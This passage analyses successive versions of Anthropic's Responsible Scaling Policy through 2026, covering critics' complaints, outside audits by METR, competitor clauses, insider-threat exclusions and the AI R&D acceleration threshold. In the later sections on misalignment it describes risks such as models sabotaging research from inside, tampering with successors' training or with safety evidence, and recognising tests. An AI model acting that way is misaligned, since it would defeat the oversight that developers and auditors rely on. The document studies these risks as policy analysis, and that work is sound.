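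The critic conceded both points but kept the rest of the complaint. In version 1.0 the "if" was at least meant to be the result of a particular test, such as passing half of the autonomy tasks, but now it was the outcome of an internal process that the policy hardly described. The critic suspected that Anthropic had been judging the risk informally all along, and was disappointed to see this written into the policy.

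The correction is right about the text, but the veto protects the public only if the people writing the report feel free to refuse, and they work for the executives who will read it. Anthropic added some protection by promising to seek criticism from other internal teams and to show staff a summary of each report.

The commenter who made the correction also noticed that Anthropic set no deadline for replacing interim measures. If Anthropic discovers that a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready, the chief executive and the RSO may approve interim measures that offer "the same level of assurance", such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. They must show their plan to the board and the Trust. Under version 1.0, if Anthropic had discovered that a released model lacked the safeguards it needed, it would have stopped offering the model to new customers,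 then investigated the failure and changed the policy.

Version 2.0 is stricter in other respects. If interim measures do not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic must withdraw the model or, where the problem is security, delete the weights. In version 1.0, senior executives only had to consider deletion. Anthropic must also pause training any equally capable model until it meets the ASL-3 security standard.

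The reader who suggested the fixed contract for the RSO also suspected that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic did drop the explicit promise, but it now says it will test such a model against the ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it, so it must write them by then.

### Outside audits

Stein-Perlman's remedy for a policy that rests on judgement was "strong third-party auditing". Anthropic promised less. It would ask outside experts for input, notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protections, and commission an outside review about once a year. The reviewers would check whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". They could confirm that a report had reached the chief executive, but would not judge whether its argument was sound. This was still more than Anthropic had offered before.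 Apart from ordinary security reviews, version 1.0 mentioned outside audits only in its guesses about ASL-4.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, replied that he knew of no third party that could currently perform such an audit, and called it "a fabricated option". As evidence, he cited METR's post *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, in which the group said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and that its top priority was the science of testing. He also said Anthropic was funding new evaluators.

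Stein-Perlman drew the opposite lesson from the same post. METR had explained that it did its early work with the companies under non-disclosure agreements, without the right to tell outsiders what it found or the access needed for a proper evaluation. For example, its testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never saw the final version. But METR also said it was excited about moving towards formal arrangements. Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic could promise METR better access before release and let it publish its findings. He was not sure this would turn out well, but thought the company "could be trying much harder". He added that auditors could examine security as well as models.

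Someone from METR then joined the discussion in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. They wrote that METR had limited capacity and could not promise thorough tests for every leading company at short notice. But they considered the companies' willingness to share access and information a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise, especially for less laborious work such as commenting on a draft policy or placing a METR employee inside a company to observe its processes. They thought it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic wanted more outside oversight but could not find anyone useful. If a company had a formal arrangement with METR and METR failed to run a test, METR would expect to take the blame publicly.

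Hatfield-Dodds's remaining point is that no organisation could have audited every important decision in October 2024. Anthropic could still have committed to giving access to those willing to do part of the job. Commenters had already argued about how hard it is to give evaluators access under Stein-Perlman's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, posted in May 2024. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, had told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". One commenter disagreed that sharing models is hard in general, saying that once a company has the system set up "it's a button you click", though the company does have to trust the evaluator. In 2026, METR announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let it test internal models and review non-public evidence.

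There was less disagreement about the goal. In *The Checklist*, Bowman had called the lack of widely respected outside adjudicators the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not directly address. Adjudicators have to be independent of the companies they judge, which limits how much Anthropic can do to create them. Bowman could not see how the RSP would pass the LeCun test unless the company committed to defer to such organisations as they became competent.

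Without auditors, outsiders depend partly on what employees are free to say. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised that no non-disparagement agreement (a contract not to criticise the company) would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns or revealing that the agreement exists. Stein-Perlman was glad to see this in a formal policy but wished Anthropic would not use such agreements at all. Staff and the company could still disagree about which criticisms count as safety concerns.

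### If a competitor races ahead

Anthropic reserved its 2023 emergency clause for extreme cases such as a reckless rogue state. A footnote to version 2.0 covers a much more ordinary situation, in which another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because the extra risk it added "would be small". It would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Lowering the safeguards would still be a policy change, so the board would have to approve it and Anthropic would have to publish it first.

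Stein-Perlman thought the idea was fine but that the footnote conflated two reasons for lowering safeguards. A company might do so while staying behind the frontier, where it adds little danger, or to win the race against someone worse. In the second case, he argued, it should not matter whether the company's own contribution to the risk is small. For example, a reckless rival might create a 10% risk of catastrophe. By overtaking it, Anthropic might create a 3% risk itself and cut the rival's to 4%. The total would fall to about 7%, but Anthropic's share would not be small. He also wanted a much louder acknowledgement from the company, stating, for instance, how many casualties a year it expected to cause and that only the greater danger of inaction could justify this.

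Another problem with reasoning from small contributions is that several companies can each decide their own contribution is negligible and together contribute a great deal. In 2023, Anthropic left competitors' models out of its baseline to avoid this kind of "race to the bottom".

In 2026, Anthropic devoted an appendix to its commitments about competitors. In a personal post that year, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee wrote that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is true of version 2.0, but it overstates the emergency clause in the 2023 version.

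### SaferAI's critique

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post quoted SaferAI's complaint that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and measures with vague descriptions and was asking people to trust it. SaferAI had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology advanced. Its main example compared the old ASL-3 trigger, a 50% success rate on the autonomy tasks, with the new AI R&D threshold.

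These are different abilities. Anthropic's changelog shows that it turned the old trigger into the checkpoint and added the AI R&D threshold separately. The example also doesn't show that Anthropic gave up numbers, since the new threshold includes the thousandfold figure. A like-for-like comparison would be between the old 50% score and the checkpoint, which requires a model to handle "a wide range" of similar tasks. SaferAI's conclusion still holds under that comparison, because the checkpoint has no pass mark and does not trigger ASL-3 protections.

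The commenter had asked what others thought of the claim, and Stein-Perlman went through it item by item.

| Part of the policy | Did he think it was weaker? | What the two texts show |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D threshold | Yes, it is much higher | A new threshold, which took over the old autonomy trigger's role |
| Biological and similar weapons | Not really, unless it leaves out moderately skilled attackers | The new definition assumes no specialised expertise |
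| ASL-3 deployment | Yes, though the changes did not feel huge | Anthropic dropped the 30-day logs and the expected hours of expert testing |
| ASL-3 security | No, but both versions are quite vague | Clearer about attackers and checks, but no promise against states that target Anthropic |

Stein-Perlman agreed that the new policy was vaguer overall, but doubted that the old one had been as precise as SaferAI suggested. His verdict on security looks slightly generous, given what Anthropic had promised about states.

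SaferAI also objected that a company that weakens a genuine commitment is not upholding it. Most of the changes concerned ASL-3 rules, which Anthropic did not yet think any of its models needed. But Anthropic also dropped a promise already in force at ASL-2, to guard against distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. It explained that ASL-2 models had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds.

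## 2025 and 2026: what became of the disputed clauses

Anthropic amended the Responsible Scaling Policy seven times between October 2024 and July 2026. Two amendments in 2025 loosened particular clauses. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the central promise of the earlier versions, and four smaller updates followed within five months.

### Version 2.1 and the ASL-4 promise

In October 2024, the only evidence that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define ASL-4 was a sentence missing from version 2.0 of its policy. The changelog for that version listed eleven changes, but not that one. Anthropic confirmed the change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025. It wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous abilities do not naturally come grouped in levels, and that it would instead reconsider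 its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This wording was in place by 2 April, and a copy stored on 13 April has the same changelog, so there is no sign that Anthropic added the admission later.

Anthropic retained a weaker promise to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reaches it. The 2023 rule required the company to define the next level while its models were still a full level below it, but to keep the new promise, Anthropic has to foresee that a particular training run will cross a threshold.

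Version 2.1 described two abilities that would require more than ASL-3 protections. One was helping a moderately resourced state weapons programme, which Anthropic defined as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the standard of a world-class state team. The other was dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic said little about the protections themselves and planned to add more later. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and in February 2026 it wrote that its higher ASLs were still "largely undefined".

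### Version 2.2 and insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, shortly before the release of Claude Opus 4. It changed one footnote about which attackers the ASL-3 security standard has to stop. Anthropic had already excluded employees working for a highly sophisticated state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised.

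Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers that called for ASL-3 security. For biological and similar weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It said they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards generally than through stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. For AI research, it was worried about a model sabotaging the company's work from inside, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

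The first argument is based on the number of possible thieves, but the number of people who could use the stolen model matters more. If a single employee put the weights online, anyone with the hardware could run the model without safeguards. The second argument is hard to reconcile with version 2.1, which required ASL-3 security for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. If theft was not the danger, that requirement had little purpose.

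The timing also looks bad, since Anthropic narrowed the standard just before having to meet it. The policy texts don't show whether Anthropic would have failed the wider version. They do support Greenblatt's case for naming the attackers, since anyone could see exactly which ones Anthropic removed.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the unconditional promise

Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, replaced that promise with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second covers what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low, and Anthropic does not commit to following this list if its rivals do not.

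The company argued that the overall danger depends on every developer. It said that if a careful company pauses to build protections while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models or influence the others.

Anthropic also said what had gone wrong with the old approach. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models come out before such studies finish. Meanwhile, the American government had turned towards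 competitiveness and growth. Some of the protections Anthropic had imagined for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, for instance, had judged its own highest security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who wrote *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He defended it by pointing out that the company could always revise the policy, though he conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably.

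The text gave that impression a good deal of support. Anthropic put the unconditional promise in the first sentence of version 2.1 and the exception for reckless competitors in a footnote thirteen pages into the main text. In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic describes the old commitment as one it made "without regard to" whether other developers would do the same, and says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others race on, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic changed the policy through the proper procedure, so it broke no rule, but it went back on what it had told the public before the event that was supposed to justify doing so. SaferAI's 2024 complaint that a company which weakens a commitment is not upholding it applies more strongly here than to anything in version 2.0.

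The better defence is that Anthropic would probably not have kept the promise under pressure. GovAI, an AI governance research group, took roughly this view in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow in practice. But it was concerned that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without replacing them with anything adequate.

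Anthropic's own replacements are Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it grades in public. GovAI valued both for their transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. One early goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run since April. The goal is much more precise than most in the 2024 policy, but Anthropic set it, ran the comparison and announced the result itself.

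### The October 2024 complaints in version 3.4

By the time version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, the policy had changed on several of the points that Stein-Perlman and his commenters had criticized in version 2.0, though their complaints may not have prompted the changes.

| Complaint in October 2024 | Version 3.4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No firm limit on the time between full assessments | A Risk Report every three to six months | Largely met |
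| Almost nothing on scheming | A separate threshold for misaligned AI | Met, with a weaker obligation |
| AI R&D threshold too high | Higher for replacing researchers | Reversed |
| No independent judge of the safety case | Outside review of Risk Reports, compulsory in some cases | Partly met |
| The board and the Trust do not decide | Both must approve if the case rests heavily on competitors' risks | Partly met |
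| Too quiet about the danger of lowering safeguards to compete | A promise to admit significant absolute risk, without casualty figures | Partly met |
| Non-disparagement agreements still possible | Same clause | Left |

**Test timing.** A Risk Report has to include test results for every model it covers, which is close to the plain six-month promise Stein-Perlman asked for. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic used the full 30 days for one report and none for the next, published six months later, the coverage dates could be about seven months apart, still less than the eight and a half months in his counterexample.

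A fourfold rise in effective compute no longer triggers anything. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. This new trigger is vaguer than the old one, under which Stein-Perlman had worried about models that fall just short of the threshold.

**Misalignment.** Anthropic now has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage making a later catastrophe much more likely. It expects the problem to appear first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with its successors' training or with evidence about its own safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes more than sixty pages to this subject. It argues, for example, that the company's models probably lack strong covert abilities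 and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists ways these conclusions might be wrong, including that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

This is a great improvement on the few sentences in version 2.0. But in version 2.1 Anthropic had promised that, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, it would explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals "to acceptable levels". It now firmly plans to report on the models' behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk. It also expects to meet the higher standard, but does not guarantee it.

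The old rule had already become hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the researcher threshold, but admitted that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

**Competitors.** An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay development for the sake of safety. If it has a clear lead in building "highly capable" models, its term for those that cross the AI R&D threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or until it loses the lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong protections that it has yet to match. The second promise is close to the conditional commitments that Stein-Perlman had proposed in his work on company commitments. Anthropic asks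 for "strong evidence" about its rivals and admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the case on which Anthropic based its argument for version 3.0. The company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in circumstances the appendix does not cover.

Anthropic also made smaller changes. It expanded the system for reporting breaches so that staff can go to an executive who does not answer to the RSO, and it published the internal policy behind the system, the kind of detail an earlier commenter had asked for. It weakened other protections. The governance measures no longer include the promise to notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protections, and Anthropic may now publish a new version of the RSP on the day the changes take effect, rather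 than beforehand.

### The AI R&D threshold in use

Anthropic has reworded this threshold more than any other. Version 2.1 split the 2024 definition in two. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher would need ASL-3 security, and one that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would need at least ASL-4 security, which meant protection against theft by states. This partly answered the objection that version 2.0 required too little for such powerful models.

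In version 3.0, Anthropic referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which need not double the pace. In response, Anthropic amended the text within six weeks to say that it meant the pace.

Under version 3.4, a company's models can meet the threshold in either of two ways. The first is being able to replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost; previously, replacing one entry-level researcher was enough. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace fits two such years into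 one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The July amendment also excludes the case where AI only offsets a slowdown in other sources of progress. Suppose a year without AI tools would now bring only a threefold gain, and the tools restore it to the earlier ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, since it fits two threefold gains into one year (3 × 3 = 9), but the threshold is not met because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wants to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a slowdown elsewhere might continue to cancel out AI's contribution. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

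Anthropic soon had to apply the threshold, and in its August Risk Report it estimated the acceleration at less than twofold. METR, which had access to the private version and other internal data, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that the acceleration was 1.97-fold, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In the example above, that would raise the yearly gain from 9 to about 76, short of the 81 needed. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

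The next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compared METR's public findings with the wording of the RSP and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted report. Stein-Perlman had used the same method in 2024, but Cotra had far better evidence to compare the policy against.

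On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's newsroom or policy pages. On 9 November, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold itself. The two statements are compatible because the definition covers both expected and observed acceleration.

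Under version 2.1, a finding of dramatic acceleration would have required Anthropic to protect its models against theft by states, although acceleration was measured differently then, so the same facts might not have led to that finding. Version 3.4 recommends security of roughly that strength for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep central logs of all its critical AI development, use AI to search those logs for threats, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. Some rules also depend on whether a particular model is "highly capable", which a finding about the general trend does not establish. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

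### What other checks can verify

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) answers much of the 2024 argument about whether a competent outside auditor existed, and it also shows how far a company can limit one. METR said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still say that it had left something out and whether its findings depended on it.

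METR had done an earlier review on weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers working on these terms can test an argument, including the parts the public cannot see, but they cannot discover facts the company left out of its report.

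Under version 3.4, a full outside review is required only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish anything except confidential information. The annual check still covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

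SaferAI applies the same criteria to every framework it rates, which allows a fairer comparison than one person's close reading of a single policy. But it is still grading what companies have written. The Future of Life Institute's index ranks Anthropic first, but a ranking cannot show whether first place is good enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this point about the company in general in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), where he wrote that a developer can be both "the best given the alternatives" and inadequate to the situation.

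Some laws now overlap with part of the RSP. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic cannot remove these duties by amending its own policy. It meets them through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and notes in version 3.4 of the RSP that the policy does not use the legal definitions of catastrophic risk. Someone who tracks only the RSP therefore sees Anthropic's voluntary promises but misses the document it wrote to comply with the law. They also miss the prospectus, where Anthropic has a reason for candour that it lacks in a voluntary policy, because companies can be liable for misleading investors.

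In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for the law to go further by requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, placing evaluators inside the companies, and limiting how fast AI may improve itself. He wrote that Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, who were to have access similar to that of employees. On 30 November he also announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and he described Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary, whereas version 1.0 of the RSP required the company to pause when protections fell behind.
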